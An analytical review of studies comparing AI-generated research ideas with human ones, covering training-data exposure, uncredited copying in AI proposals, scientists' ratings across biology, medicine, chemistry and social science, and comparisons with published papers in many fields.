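
The cost of failure would also have to be similar. Unlike differences in knowledge or judgement, which can change the scores themselves, a difference in cost can change how much the same scores are worth. Suppose one AI idea in ten succeeds. At the execution study's cost of about $2,850 per project, each success would cost about $28,500, which a lab might gladly pay. At $500,000 per project, each success would cost $5 million, and the lab might prefer less novel ideas that fail less often.

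## Whether prompting research favours language models

Researchers who study language models put most of their papers online for free, and language models are trained largely on online text. Prompting research may therefore be better covered in a model's training data than most subjects are. If that is why the AI ideas scored higher for novelty in the Stanford ideation study, the same model should do worse in a field that its training data covers less well.

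The human writers had also read about prompting, and rated their familiarity with their topics at 3.7 out of 5. The choice of topic favours the model only if training on prompting research helps it more than the writers' reading helped them, and by a wider margin than in other fields. That could happen in several ways, only some of which would also apply to research that is expensive to carry out.

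### What the training text contains

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists about AI ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They left out arXiv, the free online archive where most AI researchers post their papers, partly because many pretraining corpora, the texts from which language models first learn, already include the full text of arXiv papers. They name the data behind Meta's LLaMA models and four public collections: Dolma, The Pile, RedPajama and Common Pile.

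The archives differ mostly in how easy it is to obtain and use their papers. arXiv offers its papers for bulk download as structured source files. ChemRxiv, PsyArXiv and SocArXiv, the equivalents for chemistry, psychology and social science, mainly provide PDFs, which are harder to turn into clean text, and their licences are more complicated. bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, restrict automated downloading.

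To check whether the papers they studied were in training text, Bao and colleagues searched a sample of Dolma for paragraphs from 8,000 randomly chosen papers from 2024, all from archives other than arXiv. They split each paragraph of at least 30 words into overlapping runs of ten words and counted a match if more than half of the runs appeared in the sample. Only four paragraphs matched, and these consisted of common phrases.

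This result is weak evidence about coverage in general. The version of Dolma that Bao and colleagues searched came out in January 2024, so it would lack nearly all papers from that year, whichever archive they were on. They also describe no matching search for arXiv papers. The sample itself was large enough. It held 10 billion of the corpus's roughly three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or one in 300, so a random sample of that size should have included about 27 of the 8,000 papers if the full corpus had contained them all. The claim that models were trained on more of arXiv than of the other archives therefore depends on how developers built the corpora, which is still a good reason to believe it.

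But arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and the training of large models, so a model trained on it should be just as well prepared for very expensive AI research as for prompting research. Other fields may also be better covered in training data than their preprint archives suggest. The Pile, for example, includes a large collection of biomedical journal articles. Anthropic has not published the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders can't check what the model in the Stanford study was trained on.

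The breadth of the model's training text also gave it only a limited advantage in prompting research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training text ended in April 2024, little more than two years after chain-of-thought prompting appeared, and a doctoral student could have read the main papers from that period. No chemist can read a century of chemistry papers, so a model's broader training might give it a bigger advantage over people in chemistry than in prompting.

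### A familiar format and little equipment

Researchers who write prompting papers tend to name a weakness of language models, add one or more steps to the prompt, and compare the result with older methods on standard datasets. Someone who knows this pattern can produce a new proposal by changing the weakness or the added step. For example, chain-of-verification adds questions that check the answer, while Self-Refine, another well-known method, has the model criticise its answer and then rewrite it.

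The format helps people too. One reviewer in the Stanford study complained that a human-written proposal was almost the same as program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes code to solve a problem. The only difference was an extra step in which the model decides whether to use code. This kind of recombination may be easier for models than for people, but the study did not measure that.

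A prompting proposal also requires little practical knowledge of equipment or materials. Bao and colleagues argue that much of what scientists know about failure stays in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and laboratory gossip, and never reaches a model's training text. That gap should matter less in prompting than in a laboratory science. Of the possible advantages, this one depends most directly on choosing cheap topics. It would also help models with other small computational projects, but not with projects that require growing cells or running a large training job.

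Even in prompting, the AI proposals contained practical mistakes. One called for using StereoSet as a question-answering dataset, but a reviewer pointed out that it simply contains statements. Another included a step called "Constellation Formation" that involved a weighted sum, and the reviewer could not work out how to calculate it. Published papers explain what StereoSet contains, so training on the literature had not made Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliable even about the field's common tools.

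### Help from the program around the model

Si and colleagues also supplied their program with material on prompting. Each request for seed ideas included summaries of six published papers, including those on chain-of-verification and Self-Refine. It also included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, drawn at random from the most relevant ones the program had found. A team could provide similar material in any field with searchable abstracts, so this help is not specific to prompting.

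The program's method for ranking ideas might have benefited even more from familiar material. Si and colleagues had tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ICLR 2024 submissions. ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024, three months before that model's training text ended, so the text may have included which papers were accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-4o and 63.5 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, both trained on text ending in 2023. The gap is a reason to suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited from knowing the decisions, but it isn't proof, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a stronger model in general.

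Si and colleagues tested whether the ranking method could separate the reviewers' top quarter of the study's own ideas from the bottom quarter. It was right 53.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so it is unlikely to have produced much of the AI ideas' lead.

### Ideas that repeat each other

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a narrow range of ideas, though a model that had absorbed a rich literature might be expected to produce a wide one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas it wrote on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its text similarity to any earlier idea scored above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, until the number of distinct ideas stopped growing.

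The share of duplicates depends on how many ideas the program writes. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) generated 500 ideas, of which 138 (28 per cent) were distinct, compared with 5 per cent in the Stanford study. They also compared the titles and abstracts of AI-generated papers with those of human papers on the same topics. The AI papers were less varied in meaning, with a spread 0.81 times that of the human papers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 times for GPT-4o. A peer reviewer objected that some difference was to be expected, because the human papers came from many authors and the AI papers from one model.

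Nobody in the Stanford study was asked to write 4,000 ideas on one topic, so there is no human figure to compare with the model's 200. Repetition is also different from lack of originality, since a model could repeat an unpublished idea many times or propose a published one only once. Each Stanford reviewer saw only two to seven ideas, so the similarity among the AI ideas could hardly have lowered their scores.

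### Ideas copied from published papers

Gupta and Pruthi were mainly interested in copying. They told 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for its source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that the Stanford program wrote on 12 research topics, four were AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten came from The AI Scientist.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a method that matched an existing one part by part). A score of 4 meant the document borrowed heavily from earlier work. The experts used April 2024 as the cutoff for possible sources. Gupta and Pruthi asked the source papers' authors to confirm the suspected cases.

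They confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24 per cent), or 18 (36 per cent) if unconfirmed claims are included. Two of the four Stanford examples scored 4 or 5, and in one case study the original reviewers had not flagged the overlap. The documents did not credit their sources.

Software was not much better at detecting copies. Gupta and Pruthi had a program based on GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately copied one paper. They tested two language models, with and without a literature search, as well as a scholarly search system called OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. None was accurate enough unless it was given the source paper, because finding that paper among all the others was the hard part.

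Gupta and Pruthi won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference, but their peer reviewers raised serious objections. The experts examined no human proposals, so the study couldn't show that models copy more than people do. Experts who presume plagiarism may see it where it doesn't exist, and authors may be too quick to agree that someone has copied them. The Stanford program also searches the literature before it writes, which could itself make its ideas resemble published work.

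Gupta and Pruthi replied that looking for copying is like looking for bugs in computer code, because people who expect bugs find more of them and others can then check whether the bugs are real. They also noted that the Stanford program tells the model not to copy the papers it retrieves. That instruction makes copying harder to excuse, but it doesn't show whether a copied method came from the training text or from the search results. The difference matters for the exposure argument because a literature search could supply the same material in almost any field.

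As a rough substitute for a human group, the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search old peer reviews of human papers for complaints about copying. The complaint rates ranged from 0.8 per cent at ACL 2017 to 6.3 per cent at ICLR 2017. These are not comparable with the 24 per cent figure, because nobody had told those reviewers to presume plagiarism and search for a source. The developers of The AI Scientist disputed the findings, arguing that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common in human papers.

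The choice of documents may also have raised the rate. Gupta, one of the 13 experts, first examined ten published examples and scored six of them 4 or higher. If all six scores were upheld in the checks with source authors, only six of the other 40 documents were confirmed cases, a rate of 15 per cent.

Copying at these rates could still explain the whole AI lead in the Stanford study, but only if people copied much less than the AI did. Suppose the Stanford reviewers missed all the copying, and copied ideas scored the same on average as the others in their group. The table shows how many points each copied idea would have to lose to erase the 0.76-point novelty lead.

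| AI ideas copied | Human ideas copied | Points each copied idea must lose |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0% | 3.2 |
| 36% | 0% | 2.1 |
| 24% | 10% | 5.4 |
| 36% | 10% | 2.9 |

A loss of 3.2 points would take an average AI idea from 5.62 to about 2.4, a plausible score for a copy. But if even one human idea in ten was also a copy, erasing the lead at the 24 per cent rate would take a loss of 5.4 points per copy, which is impossible because the lowest score on the scale is 1. The Stanford reviewers caught some overlaps, and 80 reviews linked to existing papers, but Si and colleagues did not report how many of those reviews concerned AI ideas.

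### Good ideas and ideas that look new

Wide reading could help a model choose methods that work, but it could also help the model assemble ideas that merely look new to a reviewer. The Stanford results offer little support for an advantage in choosing methods, since the AI ideas had no significant lead in expected effectiveness in the ideation study and no lead at all after execution. If prompting research does favour models, the advantage was too small to show up in the finished projects.

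The evidence for the second kind is stronger, though still indirect. Bao and colleagues warn that an idea can sound original because its phrasing is unfamiliar, and names such as Empathetic Cascading Networks fit that description. An idea can also seem more original when the proposal doesn't name the method it extends, because the reviewer has to recognise that method to see how small the change is. This can take time, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts often needed more than an hour per document, about twice as long as the average Stanford review took.

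The large number of published prompting papers makes this problem worse, because new ideas are harder to find and reviewers are less likely to know the paper an old idea came from. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell after execution, as one would expect if some of the ideas had only looked new, although part of the fall was probably because some of the first scores were high by chance.

### How to test for exposure

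Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built AI Idea Bench, list knowledge leakage among the problems overlooked in assessments of AI ideas. To measure its effect, researchers would have to vary a model's training data and keep everything else as similar as possible.

Researchers could test whether exposure during training gives a model an advantage by pairing each prompting topic that had a literature before the model's training cutoff with one that emerged afterwards and costs about the same to test. People and the model would write ideas on both topics, using the same reading list and no other search. If exposure matters, the AI lead should be larger on the older topics. Comparing raw scores between old and new topics would be misleading, because a new topic has fewer published ideas and so leaves everyone more room for novelty. The human writers would also need to know both topics about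 equally well, which is hard to arrange when one is very new.

Another option is to compare fields that cost about the same but differ in how well corpora cover them. Online psychology experiments, like prompting experiments, can take only weeks and need little equipment, but according to Bao and colleagues, most common corpora leave out the full text of PsyArXiv papers. Psychology and prompting also differ in many other ways, including how reviewers judge novelty, which weakens the comparison.

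The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on an open corpus such as Dolma, leaving the prompting papers out of one copy's training text, and compare the two models' ideas. That would be expensive, and a model small enough to train twice might produce poor ideas. A cheaper option would be to take an existing open model and train one copy further on papers from a poorly covered field.

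Whichever design the researchers chose, they should have experts search for the sources of both the human and the AI ideas, and should carry out some of each. Otherwise they could find that exposure raises novelty scores without learning whether the ideas were new or good.

Neither Stanford trial included such a test, nor did the studies by Bao and colleagues or Gupta and Pruthi. Si and colleagues planned a related comparison. In July 2024 they stored AI ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, an NLP conference due to release its accepted papers in October. They intended to compare the quality of the ideas with that of the accepted papers and count how many overlapped. Storing the ideas early limits the scope for copying, but without a matching set of older topics, the comparison can't show how much exposure helps.

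A convincing test would also have to be large. Suppose researchers ran two trials of the Stanford study's size, one in a well-covered field and one in a poorly covered field, and the true AI lead varied between topics with a standard deviation of half a point. The difference between the two leads would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, more than the original lead of 0.76. To reduce the margin to 0.4, they would need about five times as many topics and ideas in each field, which would cost roughly $280,000 in total at the Stanford study's rates.

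## Scientists' ratings of AI ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science

Researchers can study AI ideas in other fields by asking working scientists to rate them, without paying people to write competing ideas. Bao and colleagues did this in what they describe as the largest survey of its kind. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from after 2023, had 26 language models suggest hypotheses on the same questions, and emailed the papers' authors to ask for ratings. Of the 112,101 scientists they invited, 6,749 (about 6 per cent) took part. The analysis uses 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

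Of the papers, 68 per cent were in biology, 20 per cent in medicine, 9 per cent in the social sciences and 3 per cent in chemistry. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv because of its place in training text, and also because they found that 73 per cent of its papers are in computing, mathematics, statistics or electronic engineering, where much of the work does not involve testing a hypothesis.

### From a paper to five hypotheses

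For each paper, OpenAI's o3-mini first picked out the stated hypotheses. It then used the introduction and any related-work section to write a short background and a puzzle, which is the question the paper addresses. In one example, the background explains that some microfinance institutions lend to groups whose members are all responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual loans. The paper's hypothesis, that members monitor and pressure one another, must not appear in either text.

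Introductions often reveal the hypothesis, so Bao and colleagues built a filter. GPT-4.1 rephrased each of 1,000 human hypotheses in 20 ways, and the researchers measured how similar each version was to its original. A similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95 per cent of the rephrasings, and they discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence above it. The filter could still miss a hint spread over several sentences. Two of the 26 systems could also search the web, where the preprints were available.

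The systems came from eight companies. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and two were research agents with web search. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and they include GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. None is a Claude model, so the results can't be compared directly with those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Stanford trials.

Each author received five AI hypotheses about their own paper. Bao and colleagues chose the five that differed most in meaning, with at least two from chat models and at least two from the reasoning models and agents. This kept authors from rating the same idea repeatedly, but it did not select for quality, whereas the Stanford program had ranked its ideas and kept the best. The survey therefore covers a varied sample of AI ideas, including ones that a researcher working with AI might have discarded.

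Authors had to answer three practice questions correctly before rating anything. Bao and colleagues also excluded people who did not remember their paper well or who had rushed and given identical ratings. About 22 per cent of participants dropped out or failed these checks.

### What the four scales measure

Authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how likely they were to study it for a new paper, a measure Bao and colleagues call adoption.

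The survey defined feasibility differently from the Stanford study, where reviewers judged whether a doctoral student could finish the project in a month or two. In the survey, a hypothesis deserved a 9 if its variables were measurable and the author could readily imagine an experiment to test it, even if that experiment would take ten years and 50,000 patients. High feasibility ratings in medicine would therefore not show that the AI ideas are affordable to test.

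The novelty scale also differed. Authors judged how far a hypothesis went beyond the background the model had received, whereas the Stanford reviewers compared ideas with existing work in general.

### Differences between fields

Average ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists rated the AI ideas as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in any other field did. Differences between fields can't come from one field getting better models, because each field received a balanced mix of ideas from all 26 models.

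Scientists in medicine were the most receptive to the AI ideas. The table shows regression results for adoption, in points on the nine-point scale. The first column compares scientists who gave similar quality ratings, and the second compares the most-cited scientists in a field with the least-cited. The third shows how much higher adoption was for an idea that an author rated one point more probable than another.

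| Field | Adoption compared with social science | Most-cited compared with least-cited | Effect of one more point of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +0.23 | −0.12 | +0.33 |
| Chemistry | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Biology | +0.12 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Social science | baseline | −0.51 | +0.27 |

Senior social scientists account for much of the difference in adoption. Bao and colleagues found no significant differences between fields among the least-cited scientists. But seniority had no significant effect on ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability, so it does not explain why social scientists rated the ideas lower on all three.

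Bao and colleagues suggest that models do badly where scholars hold competing theories and findings depend on context, because models reproduce the most common pattern in their training text and these fields have no consensus to copy. This is plausible, but social scientists may also be stricter with every idea, whoever wrote it. Respondents rated no human ideas on the same scales, so the data can't separate these explanations. More than half of the social science respondents worked in psychology and fewer than 2 per cent in economics, so "social science" is a broad label for this sample.

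### Ideas that resemble the author's own

Authors preferred AI hypotheses that resembled those in their own paper. When text similarity was 0.1 higher, out of a maximum of 1, they rated the AI hypothesis about 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel. Adoption was also 0.13 points higher than those ratings would predict.

Part of this preference may reflect knowledge, although Bao and colleagues treat it as a bias. The surveyed authors had already studied their own hypotheses. If their results supported a hypothesis, a similar AI hypothesis was more likely to be true, and they knew it was testable. Such knowledge is a poor explanation for the extra 0.13 points, which remain after adjusting for the ratings. The survey may also have strengthened the preference, because authors read a summary of their own hypotheses shortly before rating the AI ones.

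The judges in the survey already had an answer to the question that each AI idea addressed. This may have made them rate original ideas less favorably than reviewers like those in the Stanford study, who had not just finished a paper on the same question.

### Risk and the cost of failed experiments

Probability mattered most when authors decided which ideas to pursue. One extra point of probability raised adoption by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse and prefer ideas that will probably work to surprising ones.

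This aversion was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science. When a medical scientist rated one idea three points more probable than another, adoption rose by about 1.0 point, compared with 0.8 for a social scientist. The difference is statistically significant but small. Bao and colleagues think research funding explains it, because a gamble that fails in biology or medicine wastes more money.

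If they are right, the scale of a project affects which ideas scientists want as well as which they can test. But authors did not report what their projects cost, and the chemistry results are inconclusive. Chemists also run expensive experiments, yet the weight they gave to probability did not differ significantly from the weight social scientists gave it. There were so few chemistry papers that the true figure for chemistry could be as high as biology's.

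The survey data might allow a better test. Biology includes laboratory work as well as bioinformatics, where researchers mostly analyse data on computers, and chemistry has a large computational branch. If scientists are cautious because of what they lose when a project fails, those who work on computers should care less about probability than laboratory scientists in the same field. Bao and colleagues recorded each paper's subtopic but did not report this comparison.

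Cost probably doesn't explain the low weight scientists gave to novelty, since that weight was nearly the same in all four fields. The reason may be that the survey asked scientists what they would study themselves, while the Stanford reviewers scored proposals that other people would carry out. Reviewers may be impressed that a model's ideas are more novel, but many scientists may still not want to spend their own time on them.

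### What is missing for a comparison with the Stanford trials

The survey did not include human-written hypotheses for blind comparison. Authors knew that a model had written every hypothesis they rated, and some wrote to the researchers to say that they strongly disliked AI or were very enthusiastic about it. Bao and colleagues found that respondents and non-respondents were similar in age, publications, citations and past use of AI. They could not check whether the two groups felt the same way about AI, which matters because only 6 per cent of those invited took part.

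Ideas from the same models got different ratings in different fields, but the survey included no human ideas, so the ratings can't show whether models did better or worse than people in any field. Because the survey also left out arXiv, it has no ratings of prompting ideas, or of any other AI research, to compare with the four fields. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey provides no evidence on whether the ideation-execution gap exists outside prompting.

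Bao and colleagues compared human and AI hypotheses in one respect, using software to search for null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference. Scientists seldom proposed these, and every model proposed them even less often. The researchers attribute the models' lower rate to the shortage of null results in training text. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and null results are hard to publish.

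### A blind comparison in physics and astronomy

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared research plans, rather than ideas, from humans and AI models outside language research. Experts conceived eight projects, ranging from theoretical cosmology to making instrument parts with lasers, and supplied a title, background and goal for each. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did each of three models. Four physicists scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, also scored the plans.

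| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

Human reviewers rated the AI and human plans about the same, with averages of 3.51 and 3.52. But there were only eight human plans, so the human average alone has a margin of error of about half a point. The scores cover clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, but not novelty. People supplied the idea in every case, so the similar scores suggest only that models can write a convincing short plan for someone else's project.

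The blinding was also imperfect, as the physicists correctly identified 79 per cent of the AI plans and 72 per cent of the human ones. They often suspected AI when a timeline was unrealistic or used round numbers, or when a plan listed irrelevant tools. They associated a focused, feasible scope with human authors. These impressions resemble the planning problems in the Stanford trials, but the human plans did not score higher on average.

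The two AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones. Chen and colleagues found a smaller preference of the same kind in their study of student teams, where GPT-4.1 scored proposals from human–AI teams 0.18 points higher for overall quality than those from all-human teams. The difference in human reviewers' scores was only 0.04 points (95 per cent interval −0.31 to 0.40). All of those proposals were about language processing or machine learning, so they provide no evidence about other fields. Both results are a reason to distrust comparisons in which a model judges human and AI work, especially as the automated ratings in Bao and colleagues' survey had a correlation of at most 0.35 with scientists' ratings.

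### Other ratings by experts

Most other expert ratings outside language research cover only AI ideas. In an early example from 2024, *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues generated ideas in five fields but had people rate only the 460 in computer science.

Gu and Krenn (2026) recruited more senior judges for *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*. More than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found over 4,400 ideas that GPT-4 had written for them, each framed as a collaboration with an unnamed colleague. Gu and Krenn stress that an interesting idea may be impractical, so these ratings can't show which projects a group leader would fund.

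One very small study, *CrossTrace* (2026), covered AI research as well as biomedicine. Three experts rated 15 hypotheses from a model trained on examples of scientific reasoning. The biomedical hypotheses averaged 4.33 out of 5 for overall quality, and the five on AI averaged 3.53. We would expect the opposite if models did best on AI topics, but the biomedical training examples were also the most structured, and two of the three experts had a biomedical background.

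*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* compared Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans, only with other AI models. Experts rated its proposals for 11 research goals at 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They ranked it first overall among four systems, but its average rank of 2.36 was close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The most direct evidence about expensive plans comes from *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation to Address Challenges in Cardiotoxicity Research*, in which experts assessed GPT-4o's hypotheses and experimental designs for studying drugs that damage the heart. They found many of the designs too ambitious or lacking in practical detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompting proposals had similar faults, but nobody tested the GPT-4o hypotheses, so it is unknown whether a laboratory could fix such plans as cheaply.

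## AI ideas compared with published papers across fields

Published papers are a free source of human ideas in every field. Three studies from 2026 used them to judge AI ideas. One covers 12 fields, another compares machine learning with the natural sciences, and the third examines economics. All three found AI ideas narrower or weaker than published work. If models had a large advantage in the computing literature, the gap should be smallest there, but neither multi-field study found this.

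### How to compare ideas with papers in 12 fields

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, grouped published papers by the earlier work they cite into 155 research areas, ranging from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. In each run, they gave a language model the titles and abstracts of five related papers from 2020 to 2025 and told it to propose a new idea. They tried five ways of organising the task, from a single prompt to a version of Co-Scientist in which hypotheses compete in a tournament. In all but the single prompt, the model could also search for other papers that existed at the time. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

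Four small open models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, account for 99 per cent of the runs that produced these ideas. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. Tang and Yang could afford to run GPT-5.4 only on a sample of papers from 2022.

Three of their four measures rely on text embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way.

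| Measure | Calculation | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average distance between two ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance | Distance from an idea to the average position of its five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier alignment | Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year (the top 10 per cent) that also appear in the ideas | 28.5% | 36.5% |
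| Impact | Average citation score of the 20 published papers closest to the idea | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas are compared with the starting papers on breadth, and with later papers that cite at least one starting paper on the other measures. A paper's citation score is log(1 + its citations) minus the average of that value for other papers from the same area and year, so the average paper scores zero. The AI ideas therefore lie near papers with above-average citations, but their score is 0.105 lower than that of the later human papers, which corresponds to roughly 10 per cent fewer citations.

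The distance measure favours people because the models had to build on five papers together, whereas a human paper counts if it cites any one of them, perhaps only for a statistical method. Such papers would lie further away even if their authors were no more adventurous. Embeddings are also an imperfect guide to content. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) warns that two ideas with different wording may share the same scientific approach.

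The impact measure is weaker still. Tang and Yang checked it on 16,500 human papers and found a correlation of only 0.155 between a paper's own citation score and that of its neighbours. They also describe the human figure inconsistently. According to the supplement, they scored the later papers by their neighbours, as they did the AI ideas, but according to the results table, they used the papers' own citations. If the table is right, part of the gap could come from comparing different quantities, because an average over 20 neighbours tends to hide how well the most successful papers do. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the gaps in the 12 fields average about 0.07 rather than 0.105.

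### Which fields have the largest gaps

The table shows the AI score minus the human score for eight of the 12 fields. All the differences are statistically significant except those for breadth and impact in mathematics.

| Field | Impact | Breadth | Distance | Frontier alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.161 | −0.032 | −0.069 | −0.068 |
| Business | −0.143 | −0.041 | −0.059 | −0.084 |
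| Chemistry | −0.065 | −0.027 | −0.072 | −0.066 |
| Medicine | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.040 | −0.141 |
| Economics | −0.037 | −0.041 | −0.083 | −0.039 |
| Physics | −0.032 | −0.023 | −0.056 | −0.050 |
| Biology | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.088 | −0.052 |
| Mathematics | −0.006 | +0.008 | −0.045 | −0.101 |

The impact gap between AI ideas and published papers is larger in computer science than in any of the other 11 fields. It is equivalent to about 15 per cent fewer citations, compared with 3 per cent in biology. On the other three measures, the gap in computer science ranks between fifth and seventh largest. This counts against the simple claim that models do relatively well in computer science because they were trained on so much of its literature.

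The impact gap doesn't follow the cost of research either. Mathematics and much of computer science need little equipment, yet the two fields are at opposite ends of the impact column. Biology, where the areas include stem-cell culture and plant genetics, has one of the smallest impact gaps. But nobody carried out these ideas, so the comparison can't show whether expensive ones would fail more often.

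The result for computer science is weak evidence about prompting methods, which are a tiny part of the field. Tang and Yang's examples of areas in the field include cognitive radio networks, error-correcting codes and image fusion. A model could do badly on those and still do unusually well on prompting methods.

The ranking by impact may also partly reflect how widely citations vary within each field, because the score subtracts the average for an area and year but doesn't adjust for that variation. Where most papers receive only a few citations, as in much of mathematics, even a poor choice of topic can produce only a small gap.

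A stronger model might change the ranking, because the field table pools all five models and so mostly describes the four small ones. GPT-5.4, the fifth model, had no measurable impact gap (+0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.029 to 0.046). It still had the largest gaps of the five in breadth (−0.067) and distance (−0.121), so its ideas stayed near their starting papers but in well-cited areas.

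Some of the instructions favoured cheap projects, as in the Stanford trials. The prompt adapted from The AI Scientist rules out proposals that an academic lab couldn't afford. The instructions for another program, Agent Laboratory, call for a "very simple experiment" and the names of the machine-learning models to use, even when the starting papers are about parasites or forest governance. This may be why its ideas moved further from their starting papers than any other program's, yet had the largest shortfall in the following year's keywords.

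### The preference for combining existing work

Tang and Yang had a language model compare each AI idea with the five papers it started from. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas had a research question that was absent from all five papers, while 90.4 per cent introduced a new method. New questions were more common in business and sociology than in engineering and the natural sciences. There is no matching figure for human papers, so it is unclear whether people who build on the same five papers would also keep the question and change the method.

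*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares AI ideas with those in 5,994 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified about six earlier papers that had probably shaped it. Nine models then each proposed a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

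GPT-5.4-mini sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of contribution. The need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence was the motivation for 12.1 per cent of human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of AI ideas, depending on the model. The corresponding contribution, a synthesis that unites or reconciles existing work, accounted for 5.1 per cent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of AI ideas.

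The verbs in one-sentence summaries of the ideas show the same difference. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2 per cent of the ideas from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and for 2.4 per cent of human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb for 9.1 per cent of human ideas and 0.9 per cent of AI ideas. The models were more likely than people to join two methods and less likely to change one part of an existing method.

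The results for six of the nine models show how much the preference varies between the two groups of papers.

| Source of ideas | Connecting work, machine learning | Connecting work, *Nature Communications* | Synthesis, machine learning | Synthesis, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 14.0% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 11.4% |
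| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 54.2% | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 24.3% | 59.9% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 38.1% | 46.5% | 11.1% |

All nine models exceeded the human rate by more in machine learning than in the natural sciences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of ideas that connect separate work was 45 percentage points above the human rate in machine learning and 25 points above it in *Nature Communications*. The same models wrote ideas for both groups, so a difference between model generations can't explain the larger gap in machine learning. As in Tang and Yang's study, familiarity with machine learning did not bring the models closer to what people publish.

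The human papers in *Nature Communications* were concentrated in fewer categories than the machine-learning papers, so a model whose ideas fall mostly in those same categories will show a smaller gap there, even if its ideas are no better. The study measured what kinds of ideas each source produces and did not test whether they were good. An idea that combines existing work can be more valuable than one that replaces a component.

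The instructions probably encouraged the models to combine existing work. The prompt describes the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and instructs it to find gaps across the papers supplied. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested a version without the word "synthesizing" on two models. The share of ideas that connect separate work fell from 49.7 to 44.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2 to 54.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new version still requested one idea based on several papers, so it removed only some of the encouragement to combine them.

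The treatment of the human ideas had the opposite effect. They were extracted with a prompt for each paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight, so a paper that combined two methods could easily be summarised by what was new about the combination. Authors and peer reviewers could also discard obvious combinations before publication, so 12.1 per cent may understate how often researchers think of them. These differences in method make the exact size of the gap doubtful, though they would have to be very large to explain a fourfold gap.

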